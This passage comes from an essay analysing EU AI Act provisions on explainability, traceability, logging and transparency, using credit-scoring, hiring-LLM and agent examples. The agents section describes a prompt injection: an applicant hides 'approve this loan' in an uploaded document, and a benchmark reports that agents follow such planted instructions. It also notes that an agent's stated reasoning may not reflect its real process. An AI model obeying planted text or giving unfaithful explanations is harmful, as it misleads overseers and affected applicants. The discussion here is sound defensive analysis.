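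Zednik's and Creel's schemes draw different distinctions. Zednik's "why" question, about the match between the model and the world, has no exact counterpart in Creel's scheme, and Creel's run transparency has none in his. Creel compares her functional transparency to Marr's algorithmic level and her run transparency to his hardware level. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) instead matches the hardware level with a person's ability to simulate the whole model, which Creel discusses under structural transparency. These correspondences are rough.

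Floridi does not prescribe a number of levels, and he distinguishes his levels of abstraction from "levels of explanation". The five levels used here borrow his rule of stating the observables first, but they are not his. Van Leeuwen (2014), in *On Floridi's Method of Levels of Abstraction*, asks how to specify levels, which is a fair question for anyone who wants to write one into a legal duty. Zednik and Creel both analyse the computing system, so neither has a separate level for the decision procedure. In a dispute about a refused loan, though, it would be odd to leave out the bank's own conduct.

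*AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI* (Söderlund, 2025), a doctoral thesis on EU technology law, also uses the phrase "levels of abstraction", but for levels of the concept of transparency itself. It considers transparency as an objective in its own right, an ideal of good governance, a tool in the form of specific legal duties, and a "floating signifier" (a term whose meaning changes with the speaker). These levels do not rank explanations by technical depth, and none of them is a level at which anyone could explain the refused loan.

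### A scorecard with thousands of terms

Suppose a lender replaces the 600 trees with a scorecard, hoping to settle the question of explainability. The scorecard has 4,000 terms, most of them taken from bank transactions. Each term adds or subtracts a fixed number of points. For instance, a card payment at a petrol station after midnight subtracts 0.2 points. An applicant needs 600 points. This scorecard has the same form as one with two or three terms.

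Creel discusses a test by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who calls a model "simulatable" if a person can step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. At ten seconds a term, the long scorecard's 4,000 terms would take about eleven hours, so it fails the test that the short one passes, although its arithmetic is no harder. Creel thinks that even passing would not be enough, because someone who has followed one input through to its output may still not understand the model as a whole. She also notes that size alone can make a program opaque, even when a smaller program of the same kind would be easy to understand.

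Whether the long scorecard is explainable again depends on the level. Its internal computation is addition, and anyone can look up what a given term contributes. A single output is harder to explain. Suppose an applicant scores 588 after deductions of 430 points spread over about 2,000 terms, and would have passed without the ten largest deductions, which total 30 points. The lender can list those ten exactly, without a post-hoc method. The list is an adequate answer to "what would have changed the result?", but a poor one to "what did you hold against me?", because it covers only 7% of the points deducted.

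The global behaviour is the most difficult to explain. Age does not appear in the scorecard, but several hundred small terms, such as those for late-night spending, streaming services and rent payments, might together penalise young people heavily. Nobody would see this by reading the terms one at a time, so the lender would have to test the scorecard on many applicants, as it would a black box.

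These levels are hard to tell apart in a very short scorecard. The table of points is the internal computation, it shows the global behaviour, and anyone can read the reasons for a single result from it. People who have a short scorecard in mind can easily come to think of explainability as one property that a model either has or lacks. With more terms, an explanation at one level no longer serves for all of them.

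### A language model that screens job applicants

A recruitment firm gives a large language model a job description and a CV, and instructs it to reply "invite" or "reject". The firm can easily describe the decision procedure. It can also describe the general logic, though there is little to describe. The developer trained the model to predict text and then to follow instructions. Nobody trained it on this employer's past hiring, so its criteria come from the instruction and from whatever it learned about jobs and people in general training.

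The firm can study the model's global behaviour by sending in thousands of CVs that differ only in one detail, such as the year of graduation. The results hold for the instruction it tested, so the firm would be wise to repeat the tests after rewording the instruction. For a single rejection, it can delete lines of the CV and resubmit it, as with the tree-based hiring model. It can also ask the model to explain the rejection, but the fluent reply is more generated text and may not match what drove the rejection.

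The last level is the internal computation, which the field of mechanistic interpretability studies. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., November 2026) describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it. According to the survey, developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, and the gap may widen as models grow.

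The most relevant technique is circuit tracing. *ADAG* (2026) defines a circuit as the part of a model's computation that is relevant to a particular output. *WASD* (2026) describes a version of the technique developed by the AI company Anthropic, in which researchers replace parts of the model with more interpretable components trained to approximate the originals. They run one prompt through this replacement model and measure how strongly the active components influence each other and the output. The result is a graph that runs from the words of the prompt to the output. Someone must then decide what each component represents. People used to do this by hand, which is laborious, but *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) presents a way to do it with language models.

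For the rejected candidate, such a graph might show that a component labelled "gap in employment" became active at a certain line of the CV and pushed the model towards "reject". Resubmitting CVs, however many times, could not provide this information about the inside of the model. Researchers have had clearer successes with smaller targets. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) describes how OpenAI researchers studied the part of an image-recognition network that detects curves, and set out to translate the circuit into explicit steps and rebuild it from scratch in a new network. Developers also use these methods on current products. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic analysed the internal activity of its model Claude as part of a safety audit.

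The graph would still leave much of the rejection unexplained. It describes the replacement model, which only approximates the one the firm uses, and it covers only one prompt. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes the available maps of deployment-sized models as partial and made prompt by prompt. *ADAG* lists two open questions: whether the steps in a circuit form an algorithm that humans can understand, and whether we can learn anything about other outputs from a circuit found for one. The firm therefore could not assume that the next candidate with an employment gap would be treated the same way for the same reason.

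Orgad and colleagues add three practical obstacles. First, many studies examine how a model produces a single next word or word fragment, while people use models to write long answers. If the recruitment model writes a page of analysis before it replies "reject", a graph for the final word leaves out most of the process. Second, outsiders often cannot use the findings, such as the finding that two layers of a network interact. Third, most methods require direct access to the model's internal values. A recruitment firm that rents a proprietary model over the internet lacks that access, even if it is the provider of the screening system under the Act.

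There is also no agreed way to check the results. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A later study found that both were partly right, but that their methods made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues also cite work suggesting that several circuits can fit the same behaviour equally well, and warn that changing how researchers measure importance can change how the components rank. A market surveillance authority that received a circuit diagram from a provider would have no standard procedure for checking whether it was accurate.

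At the end of 2026, researchers can trace parts of what happens inside a large language model for a chosen prompt, and sometimes learn something important from it. They cannot fully explain why such a model rejected a candidate, or derive a general rule for its rejections from its internals. The field is moving quickly, so this could change by December 2027, when the high-risk rules apply to recruitment systems.

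### What a mandate for "explainable AI" would demand

Somebody can explain every system discussed so far at some level, including the language model. A law that required "explainable AI" without naming a level could therefore mean almost anything. For the 600-tree credit model, the possibilities look like this:

| Level named in the mandate | What someone would have to supply | Could the 600-tree model stay on sale? |
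|---|---|---|
| Decision procedure | The bank's account of who decides and who can override | Yes |
| General logic | A few pages in the manual | Yes |
| Global behaviour | Test results for different kinds of applicant | Yes, after testing |
| Reasons for one output | An account of each refusal | Yes, if a post-hoc explanation counts |
| Internal computation | An account that a person can follow | Probably not |

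The words "that a person can follow" matter in the last row because, without them, the company would only have to disclose the computation. It could hand over the 600 trees, and the developer of a language model could hand over billions of numbers. Both companies would reveal some trade secrets, but the mandate would not rule out any model.

Much of the disagreement about the Act probably comes from people having different levels of explanation in mind. A provider can partly meet Bell and colleagues' broad definition of transparency by explaining the system's general logic. Someone who thinks the Act requires an explanation of the internal computation will conclude that it bans most modern machine learning. People can therefore agree on every fact about the credit model and still disagree about whether the Act requires explainable AI.

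Even a duty at the less demanding levels is useful. An applicant who doesn't know that a model was involved cannot question its result, and an authority can learn a lot from good test data. But CERRE argues that explanations of individual outputs are essential for effective human oversight and for fundamental rights. It regretted that the Commission's 2021 draft, as CERRE read it, required only global explanations. The level that an article of the final Act requires depends on its wording, and may differ for the bank and the applicant.

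Söderlund approaches the choice by asking what a provider can know. A company can know how it prepared its data, which training techniques it used, how it tested the model and how accurate the model is. Even a careful developer may be unable to know other things, such as the inner workings of the most complex models or their long-term effects on society. Söderlund argues that lawmakers should distinguish between the two, because some aspects may go beyond what they can reasonably require of providers. Testing a black box with another algorithm does not fully solve the problem, because people must then decide whether to trust that algorithm.

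A strict reader could reply that if a company cannot know why its model refuses people, that may be a reason not to use the model for loans, rather than a reason to relax the duty. Nobody has to use a language model to screen job applicants, either. This reply has some force, but it assumes that the law requires an explanation at a level the company cannot reach. To exclude black-box models, a strict reader must either find a duty in the Act to make the internal computation understandable, or show that an explanation of a single refusal is unreliable unless someone understands the computation behind it.

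## What the Act means by traceability

Such a duty might come from the Act's use of the word "traceability", which could mean two things when applied to a loan refusal. Traceability of events means that an investigator can find out which figures the bank entered, which version of the model ran, what it produced and who let the result stand, as well as how the company built the model. Traceability of reasons means that the investigator can see why, inside the model, those figures led to a refusal. The company behind the 600-tree credit model can provide traceability of events with ordinary record-keeping software, but it may need a different model if the Act requires traceability of reasons.

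In the EU's general food law, traceability means being able to follow a food through production, processing and distribution. An inspector can use a batch number to find the dairy that made a yoghurt, but not to find out why the yoghurt went sour. The AI Act doesn't define the word, so readers have to infer its meaning there from how the drafters used it.

### The 2019 guidelines and the 2020 checklist

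EU policy papers on AI used the word "traceability" before the Act did. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel set up by the Commission, published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. Transparency is one of the guidelines' seven requirements. PANELFIT, a research project on ethics and data protection, summarises the three parts of transparency as traceability, explainability and communication. Traceability means documenting the data, the labelling, the algorithms and the system's decisions. Explainability means being able to explain the system's technical processes and the related human decisions. Communication includes telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are.

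These parts partly overlap in the guidelines. Traceability is meant to help people find out why a decision was wrong, and technical explainability means that decisions can be "understood and traced" by human beings. A strict reader could conclude that tracing a decision includes following its reasons. But the guidelines also state that traceability "facilitates" explainability, which suggests that a system can have one without the other.

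The High-Level Expert Group on AI's 2020 checklist, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, is based on the guidelines but is clearer. Under traceability, organisations check whether they can trace which data the system used for a decision and which model or rules led to it, and whether they log decisions adequately. For the refused loan, the answers would be three figures, a version number and a log entry. Under explainability, organisations check whether they explained the decision to users and whether they keep surveying users to see if they understand it.

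The group accepts that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output, or which combination of inputs contributed to it. For these "black box" models it recommends other measures, including traceability, auditability and clear communication about what the system can do, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. This advice makes sense only if a system can be traceable even when nobody can explain its outputs. However, the group loosely calls these substitutes "other explainability measures", a phrase that a strict reader could quote against this interpretation.

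ALTAI was a voluntary self-assessment tool that expressed the group's opinion, not the Commission's. It shows how people in EU AI policy used the word shortly before the Commission drafted the Act, but it doesn't determine what the Act means. Recital 27 of the Act also uses "traceability" and "explainability" side by side. The legislators therefore had both words available when they wrote the article on logs, but used only "traceability".

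### Automatic logging under Article 12

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The next paragraph, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, gives the aim as "a level of traceability of the functioning" of the system that suits its intended purpose. To reach that level, the system must be able to record events relevant for:

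- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system after sale
- helping the deployer monitor the system in operation

Under the second half of the sentence, the provider reaches the appropriate level of traceability, whatever it is, by making the system record events. A higher level would mean recording more events, or recording them in more detail. This makes it difficult to argue for a stricter reading, in which a model's "functioning" includes how it gets from inputs to outputs and a sensitive purpose such as credit scoring calls for a high level of traceability.

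The strict reader has a better argument from the list of risks, since a credit model that discriminates by age presents a risk to fundamental rights. But the bank can notice such a risk without knowing the reasons for any single refusal. If it logs 9,000 applications in six months, it can compare how often the model refuses younger and older people with similar incomes and balances. A large gap would be a good reason to investigate.

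Article 12 specifies the contents of a log for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that searches a crowd for faces on a watchlist. The log must at least contain:

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

Suppose the software matches a passer-by to a photograph of a wanted person. The required log would show the captured image, the database and the officers who confirmed the match. It would not have to show which facial features produced the match or how close the match was. These systems are among the most intrusive that the Act allows, yet the Act only requires their logs to record events. It would therefore be surprising if the general wording of the same article required reasons for a credit model's outputs.

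For all other systems, providers must decide for themselves what to record. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* page, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on this. The page connects Article 12 to common engineering practices. For example, developers can give each dataset a unique identifier and each training run an identifier that lets them reconstruct how they produced the model. These practices provide thorough traceability, and they all concern events.

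### A log entry for the refused loan

The company's system might record the refusal like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Application | 2029-004417 |
| Time of assessment | 14 March 2029, 10:42:07 |
| Model version | 3.2 |
| Age | 32 |
| Income | $50,000 |
| Account balance | $4,000, read from the bank's account system at 10:42:05 |
| Estimated risk | 0.14 |
| Refusal limit | 0.10 |
| Output | Refuse |
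| Loan officer | Employee 0318 |
| Officer's action | Opened 10:51:20, refusal upheld 10:51:48 |

An investigator could learn a lot from this entry without knowing how the 600 trees work. If the applicant's salary of $2,500 reached the account that afternoon, the entry shows that the system read the balance a few hours too early. If the bank was supposed to have switched to version 3.3 in February, it shows that the bank had not. The officer spent only 28 seconds on the case, which is not much time for a review, and if most of that officer's entries look similar, the bank has a problem with human oversight.

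The entry still does not show whether the applicant's age made a difference, or whether the past loans used in training were a fair sample. The company could also log what each of the 600 trees added to the total, but that would only preserve the printout that nobody can follow. If it logged the result of an explanation tool, such as "main factor: account balance", the log would prove that the tool had reported this, but the report could still be wrong.

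The log is still a good starting point for finding the reasons. If the company has a working copy of version 3.2, the investigator can enter the same figures, check that the result is again 0.14, and then change the age to 45 to see whether the model approves the loan. Without the exact inputs and the version number, this test might reveal something about the current model but little about this refusal. But Articles 12 and 18 do not expressly require the company to keep a working copy. If it overwrites each version with the next, the investigator could not run this test even with perfect logs.

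Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, whose framework for checking compliance with the Act is discussed below, recommend logs that reveal tampering, a measure they take from an auditors' manual. Article 12 does not mention tampering, but a log that the bank's staff could edit undetected would be poor evidence in a dispute about the bank's conduct.

Article 13 requires the company's instructions to describe, where relevant, the mechanisms that let the bank "properly collect, store and interpret the logs". A loan officer who sees "0.14" needs to know that it is an estimated risk of non-payment and that higher is worse. The company could explain the log's format in this way without knowing why the model arrived at 0.14.

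### How long the records last

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control. The bank will usually hold them if the credit model runs on its own computers, but the company may hold them if it runs the model as an online service. Article 19, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. A bank that builds its own model must keep the logs with the records it holds under financial services law, so it may have to keep them longer.

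Providers must keep technical documentation much longer, for ten years after the system goes on the market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* page. The same duty covers the quality-management documents and the declaration of conformity. Member states must also decide what happens to the documentation if a provider goes bankrupt.

An applicant who waits eight months to complain might therefore find that the log of the refusal has been lawfully deleted, while a detailed file on how the company built the model still exists. Six months would be a strangely short minimum if the legislators had meant logs mainly to help individuals find out the reasons for decisions. It makes more sense for companies watching for faults in a product.

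### Recital 71

Recital 71 comes closest to defining traceability. According to the European Commission's *Recital 71* page, traceability is made possible by "comprehensible information" on how high-risk systems "have been developed and how they perform throughout their lifetime". The recital lists records, technical documentation and automatic logs as the means.

The system's development and performance have to be comprehensible, and a company can describe both clearly without being able to explain a particular output. A strict reader can argue for more by pointing to the word "comprehensible" and to the fact that the documentation should cover the algorithms. A provider could not meet these requirements by handing over billions of unlabelled numbers.

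Researchers who turn the Act into checklists have read it in much the same way. In *Assessing High-Risk Systems*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) start from the seven requirements of the 2019 guidelines and add four categories from the Act: quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. They describe these additions as the mechanisms that ensure traceability, and keep transparency as a separate category. They place explainability among the properties of the model, and traceability among the processes by which an organisation produces and manages a system. Their proposal has no official standing, but it shows that people can build a working compliance scheme on this reading.

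### The strict reader's best text

The best evidence for a stricter reading is in the technical documentation, which Article 11 requires the provider to keep up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents, and several items go well beyond a record of events:

- the general logic of the system and its algorithms
- the key design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them
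- the goal the provider built the system to pursue, and "the relevance of the different parameters"
- any trade-offs the provider made in choosing technical solutions to meet the Act's requirements
- an assessment of the technical measures needed to help deployers interpret the system's outputs
- the system's accuracy for specific groups, and its potentially discriminatory impacts

Annex IV requires a lot of explanation, covering the system's general logic and much of its global behaviour. The company would have to test how the credit model treats applicants of different ages and record the results. A provider that filed only version numbers and test dates would clearly break the law.

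The phrase "the relevance of the different parameters" is less clear. In machine learning, "parameters" usually means the numbers a model learns in training, and the 600 trees contain thousands of them. Nobody could usefully state the relevance of each one. If the word instead means the factors the system uses, the company would have to state how much age, income and balance matter in general, which it can estimate by testing. The second reading is more plausible because the phrase appears in a list of "design specifications", and developers choose the factors but not the learned numbers. On either reading, the requirement concerns the system as a whole, so the company would not have to explain why it refused this applicant.

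The item on trade-offs may matter more in practice. Suppose the company considered a short scorecard, found that it predicted defaults slightly less well, and chose the 600-tree model. If it made that choice while working out how to satisfy Article 13, it must document the choice as a trade-off between technical solutions. An authority could then read the company's reasons for preferring a model that is harder to interpret, and might find them weak. The company must also assess which aids the bank needs to interpret the model's output, and it will have to defend its assessment if it concludes that the bank needs none.

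The duty to record trade-offs constrains careless use of black boxes, but it also implies that providers may make trade-offs. If the Act allowed only interpretable models, providers would have no trade-off involving interpretability to record. The 2019 guidelines similarly accepted that developers might have to trade some explainability for accuracy, or the reverse.

The documentation's purpose also limits what it requires. Under Article 11, the file must demonstrate that the system meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 and give authorities and outside assessors what they need to check this. If Article 13 requires the bank to be able to follow the reasons for each refusal, the file must show how the company achieved that, but Annex IV does not require more explanation than Article 13 does. The Commission can amend Annex IV as technology advances, and might one day require test results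 for explanation tools, but Article 11(3) gives it this power only to ensure that the file contains enough information to assess compliance.

The applicant does not receive the file either. The company writes it for authorities and assessors, and even the bank is entitled only to the instructions for use. The company could therefore keep an excellent account of the model's general logic for ten years without it helping anyone who was refused a loan.

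### AI agents

Traceability of events becomes more valuable when the system is an AI agent, because people check an agent's work much less often than it acts. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a system built on a language model that receives a goal, divides it into tasks, acts through software tools, and adjusts its plan to the results.

Suppose the bank replaces the credit model with such an agent. It reads the applicant's payslips, queries a credit register, recommends a refusal and sends it to a loan officer for approval. It also writes a paragraph explaining that the applicant's income is too unstable. But the log of its tool calls shows that it searched the register by name without a date of birth, and that the register returned two unpaid debts belonging to someone else.

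An officer who relied on the written explanation would recheck the payslips and find nothing wrong. With the log, the officer can see the mistake in a minute. The officer still can't be certain whether the debts caused the refusal, but knows enough to discard the result and start again. Syed and colleagues warn that the reasoning an agent states may not reflect the process that produced its output. Recording that reasoning in a log proves only that the agent wrote it and doesn't make it more reliable.

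Records of what the agent read also matter for security. Language models do not reliably distinguish their operator's instructions from other text they read, so an applicant could hide the sentence "approve this loan" in an uploaded document. In one benchmark cited by the survey, an agent built on GPT-4, now an old model, followed planted instructions in roughly a quarter of cases. If the bank logged only the application and the decision, an investigator would see an unusually generous approval, but a log that included the document's text would also show the likely cause. Agents can carry information from one session to another, so the log should also include whatever the agent retrieved from memory.

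Much of what an investigator wants to know about an agent's refusal is what the agent looked up, what came back and who approved the next step. A log can capture all of that, whereas most of what the investigator would want to know about a refusal by the 600 trees is inside the model. But the agent might refuse the loan again even when given the correct register entry and the same payslips, and the log would not show why. Rerunning the case is also less informative than with the trees, because a language model can answer differently each time and the register may have changed. The bank would therefore need to store what the register returned, as well as the fact that the agent queried it.

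Article 12 sets no special minimum for agents, but "events" easily covers tool calls and approvals. A log containing only the application and the final refusal would hardly let the bank monitor how the agent operates, so it would probably fall short of Article 12 even if the Article is read as not requiring reasons. A fuller log would contain copies of payslips, register entries and perhaps other people's debts, and data protection law would limit how long the bank could keep them.

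## What the Act means by transparency

If a provider must supply reasons as well as records, the duty most likely comes from Article 13, which has "transparency" in its heading, or from Article 14 on human oversight. Article 13 covers the software company's duties to the bank and does not mention the loan applicant. The Act's list of definitions does not include transparency, so readers have to work out its meaning from the two articles, the recitals and the changes made to the text during negotiations.

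### Article 13(1), phrase by phrase

Article 13(1), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to make a high-risk system's operation "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret" its output and "use it appropriately". It also requires an "appropriate type and degree of transparency" and links this to providers' and deployers' obligations under the Act.

**"Designed and developed".** The duty applies to how the system is made, so a manual alone may not be enough. Suppose the credit model displayed only the word "refuse". A loan officer could not tell an applicant with an estimated risk of 11%, just over the limit, from one with 60%, and no manual could supply the missing number. The company would have to change the system to display the estimate. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, also read the phrase as requiring providers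 to adopt technical measures that foster transparency. Such measures, like displaying the estimate, need not reveal the model's inner workings.

Article 13 requires only that the system be "sufficiently transparent" for a stated purpose. Because that purpose concerns the deployer, the same system could be transparent enough for one deployer and too opaque for another. A company that sells to large banks with credit-risk departments can assume its customers know more than one that sells to furniture shops offering payment by instalments.

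**"A system's output".** The Act gives examples of outputs (predictions, content, recommendations and decisions) but doesn't define the word. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) treats this as a serious omission, because explanation tools also work with internal outputs, such as the weight a model gives to a feature. If those counted, the bank would need to be able to interpret them too. But the Act's definition of an AI system refers to outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments". The estimate of 0.14 and the refusal fit that description, but the amounts that the 600 trees add to the total hardly do, because nobody acts on them.

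**"Enable deployers to interpret".** This is the hardest phrase. An officer who can interpret 0.14 might know any of the following:

- that the figure is an estimated risk of non-payment, and that the limit is 0.10
- how far to trust the figure, for instance that the model overestimates the risk for people under 35
- why this applicant got 0.14 and not 0.08

In ordinary usage, "interpret" often means something like the second item. A doctor interpreting a cholesterol result knows the normal range and what can distort the test, but usually not how the laboratory's machine works. But the doctor also knows what cholesterol does to arteries and can connect the number to the patient. The loan officer has no comparable theory about 0.14, which suggests the officer needs more help than the doctor.

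The phrase "use it appropriately" rules out the narrowest meaning of "interpret". Appropriate use sometimes means disregarding the figure, and an officer who knows only the scale and the limit cannot tell when to do that.

Article 13 requires an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency, judged by the obligations in Section 3 of the high-risk chapter (Articles 16 to 27). Under that section, the bank must follow the instructions, assign overseers, monitor the system and suspend its use if it presents a risk. When the bank assesses the system's impact on fundamental rights, Article 27 requires it to take account of the information the company supplied under Article 13. To do all this, the bank mainly needs to know how the model behaves across many applicants. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, in Article 86. Article 13 therefore does not expressly oblige the company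 to give the bank what it needs to explain a decision to the applicant, even though the bank may have no other information to rely on.

### The instructions for use

Every high-risk system must come with instructions containing "concise, complete, correct and clear information" that deployers can understand. Article 13(3) lists the minimum contents. They include the accuracy the provider measured and what could reduce it, the foreseeable circumstances in which the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and the maintenance it needs. When appropriate, they also include its performance for specific groups of people. Three items concern making sense of an output:

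- Point (b)(iv): "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities and characteristics "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output"
- Point (b)(vii): "where applicable", information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately
- Point (d): the human oversight measures, including technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs

Point (b)(iv) is the closest Article 13 comes to the word "explainable". As worded, it requires the provider to describe a capability, not to build one. "Where applicable" most naturally means "if the system has such a capability". If the credit model comes with a tool that lists the main factors behind each refusal, the company must describe the tool; otherwise, it can leave the item out.

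A broader reading would make the item "applicable" whenever people need an explanation of the output, as they do in lending. But that would turn an entry in a manual into a design requirement, which legislators would more naturally have put in Article 13(1). Even on the narrower reading, a bank comparing two products could see that only one of them offers explanations, which serves one of the stated aims of Article 13, helping deployers choose the right system.

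The qualifier is more puzzling in point (b)(vii). Article 13(1) requires, without exception, that deployers can interpret the output, and a phrase in the list of what the instructions must contain can't remove that requirement. The qualifier probably covers systems whose output needs no commentary, such as a safety component that stops a lift when someone is in the doorway.

Point (d) has no such qualifier, but it refers to measures "put in place", so a company with none would have nothing to list. It would still have to defend that choice in its technical documentation, because Annex IV requires an assessment of the measures deployers need.

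Someone also has to interpret the output of an explanation tool. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 32-year-old loan applicant as an example. Here, the bank suggests that she raise her balance from $4,000 to $14,000. It does not follow that $15,000 would also be enough, or that the advice will still hold when she has saved the money and is 34, but she may assume both. Günther and colleagues propose attaching a card to each explanation that sets out which conclusions are valid, so that the provider interprets the explanation and the reader does not have to guess. Their loan card is for the applicant, but a loan officer could make the same mistakes. If the company supplies an explanation tool, the information under point (b)(vii) should cover how to read its results.

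### Interpretation tools in Article 14

Under Article 14(4), the people overseeing a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Point (c), which covers interpreting output, adds the words "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available".

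The Act therefore gives explanation tools as an example of something to take into account. "For example" implies that an overseer might manage with other aids. "Available" implies that nobody has to invent a new method, but the article doesn't specify whether the word covers only tools supplied with the system or any tool on the market. If it covers any tool on the market, a company that ignored a good free one would be in a weak position.

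Point (c) is still a better basis for a duty to explain individual outputs than anything in Article 13, partly because of the word "correctly". An officer who has been misled about the reasons for a refusal has not interpreted it correctly, so a tool that gives false reasons would count against the company.

Under point (d), the overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse the output "in any particular situation". Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, connect this to the previous point because interpreting the output lets the overseer decide whether to overrule it. Suppose the officer knows that the applicant's salary will arrive tomorrow. If a tool reports that the low balance was decisive, the officer has a good reason to overturn the refusal. Without that report, the officer cannot know that the salary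 matters.

The officer could also overturn a refusal without knowing the model's reasons if, for instance, the applicant has a very secure job and the model has no information about jobs. In other uses, the overseer has no time to read reasons, as when a surgeon watching a robot needs to know when to press the stop button. The words "appropriate and proportionate" allow for such differences. A court might well decide that loan officers need some account of individual refusals but that surgeons do not need one for each movement of the robot. No court has ruled on either question, and a company that gives loan officers nothing about individual cases would be taking a legal risk.

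### Recitals 27 and 72

Recital 27 contains the Act's clearest link between transparency and explainability. It refers to the 2019 ethics guidelines and describes transparency as developing and using AI in a way that "allows appropriate traceability and explainability". Transparency also includes making people aware that they are dealing with an AI system, informing deployers of the system's capabilities and limitations, and informing affected persons of their rights.

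The recital does not specify a level of explanation beyond "appropriate". It also presents the guidelines' principles as non-binding and adds that developers should build them into AI models "when possible", which makes it unlikely that legislators wanted a strict product requirement. Still, the recital makes it difficult to argue that transparency under the Act has nothing to do with explainability.

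According to Recital 72 of the AI Act, Article 13 is meant to address the opacity and complexity of certain systems and to help deployers fulfil their obligations. Deployers should be able to "understand how the AI system works", evaluate it, and know its strengths and limitations. The instructions should take account of the "needs and foreseeable knowledge" of the intended deployers and, where appropriate, include examples, for instance of uses that the provider rules out.

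How a system works falls under general logic in the five levels of explanation, and its strengths and limitations fall under global behaviour. The recital refers to single outputs only when it mentions measures that help deployers interpret them.

| Provision | What the provider must do | Level of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13(1) | Make the system transparent enough for the bank to interpret outputs and use them appropriately | General logic and global behaviour; reasons for one output on a stronger reading |
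| Article 13(3)(b)(ii), (iii) and (v) | State accuracy, risks and, when appropriate, performance for specific groups | Global behaviour |
| Article 13(3)(b)(iv) | Describe any ability of the system to help explain its outputs | Reasons for one output, but only a description of the tool |
| Article 13(3)(b)(vii) | Give information for interpreting outputs, where applicable | General logic and global behaviour |
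| Article 13(3)(d) | Describe the oversight measures and any technical aids | Decision procedure, plus whatever the aids provide |
| Article 14(4)(c) | Enable the overseer to interpret outputs correctly | Reasons for one output, where appropriate |
| Recital 27 | Nothing binding | None specified |
| Recital 72 | Nothing binding; guides the reading of Article 13 | General logic and global behaviour |

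None of these provisions separately requires a company to explain a system's internal computation. A company might choose to do so, or might find that it can't give reliable reasons for individual outputs otherwise.

### From the 2021 draft to the adopted text

The Commission published its draft on 21 April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, and Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, according to the Council of the European Union (2023). Negotiations between the institutions began the same day. The drafts call deployers "users", but the role is the same.

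| Version of Article 13(1) | How transparent the system had to be |
|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately |
| Council, December 2022 | Enough for users and providers to meet their obligations, and for users to understand the system and use it appropriately |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Enough for providers and users to reasonably understand how the system functions, with all available technical means used to make its output interpretable |
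| Adopted Act, 2024 | Enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately |

The Council removed Article 13(1)'s phrase about interpreting the output, though it does not seem to have opposed the idea. The French government, which chaired the Council's meetings in early 2022, proposed changes to Articles 8 to 15 in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). It said the changes to Article 13(1) would simplify the text and indicate that transparency should help users with "interpretability of the output". In Article 14(4), it wanted to clarify that the provider is responsible for the technical requirements and to keep those requirements from being "too excessive".

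The Commission wanted overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations. The Council deleted "fully". Under the Commission's point (c), overseers were to interpret outputs with regard "in particular" to the system's characteristics and the available interpretation tools. The Council dropped the characteristics and replaced "in particular" with "for example". The adopted Act has the same wording.

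Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023), in *Explainability in AI Policies*, followed the drafting up to November 2022 and concluded that the Council's text weakened transparency and explainability in favour of traceability and oversight. This is broadly fair, but they go too far on Article 14(4)(c), where they think interpretation became a mere possibility. The Council's text kept the duty to enable correct interpretation and changed only the use of tools into an example.

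Parliament, by contrast, proposed amendments that would have added a definition of transparency to Article 13(1). Providers placing a high-risk system on the market would have had to use "all technical means available in accordance with the generally acknowledged state of art" to ensure that they and users could interpret its output. Users were to know in general terms how the system works and what data it processes, so that they could explain its decisions to affected people under a new right to an explanation.

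Parliament also wanted the instructions to state how far the system "can provide an explanation for decisions it takes". It changed "fully understand" to "sufficiently understand" in Article 14(4) and left point (c) unchanged.

The final Act left out the definition, and Article 13(1) returned almost word for word to the Commission's draft. Parliament's item on explanations probably became point (b)(iv), reworded and with "where applicable" added. Parliament's wish for instructions that support informed decisions, with illustrative examples of a system's limitations, moved to Recital 72. The right to an explanation became Article 86, but without the words that connected it to the provider's duty under Article 13.

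### What the dropped amendment shows

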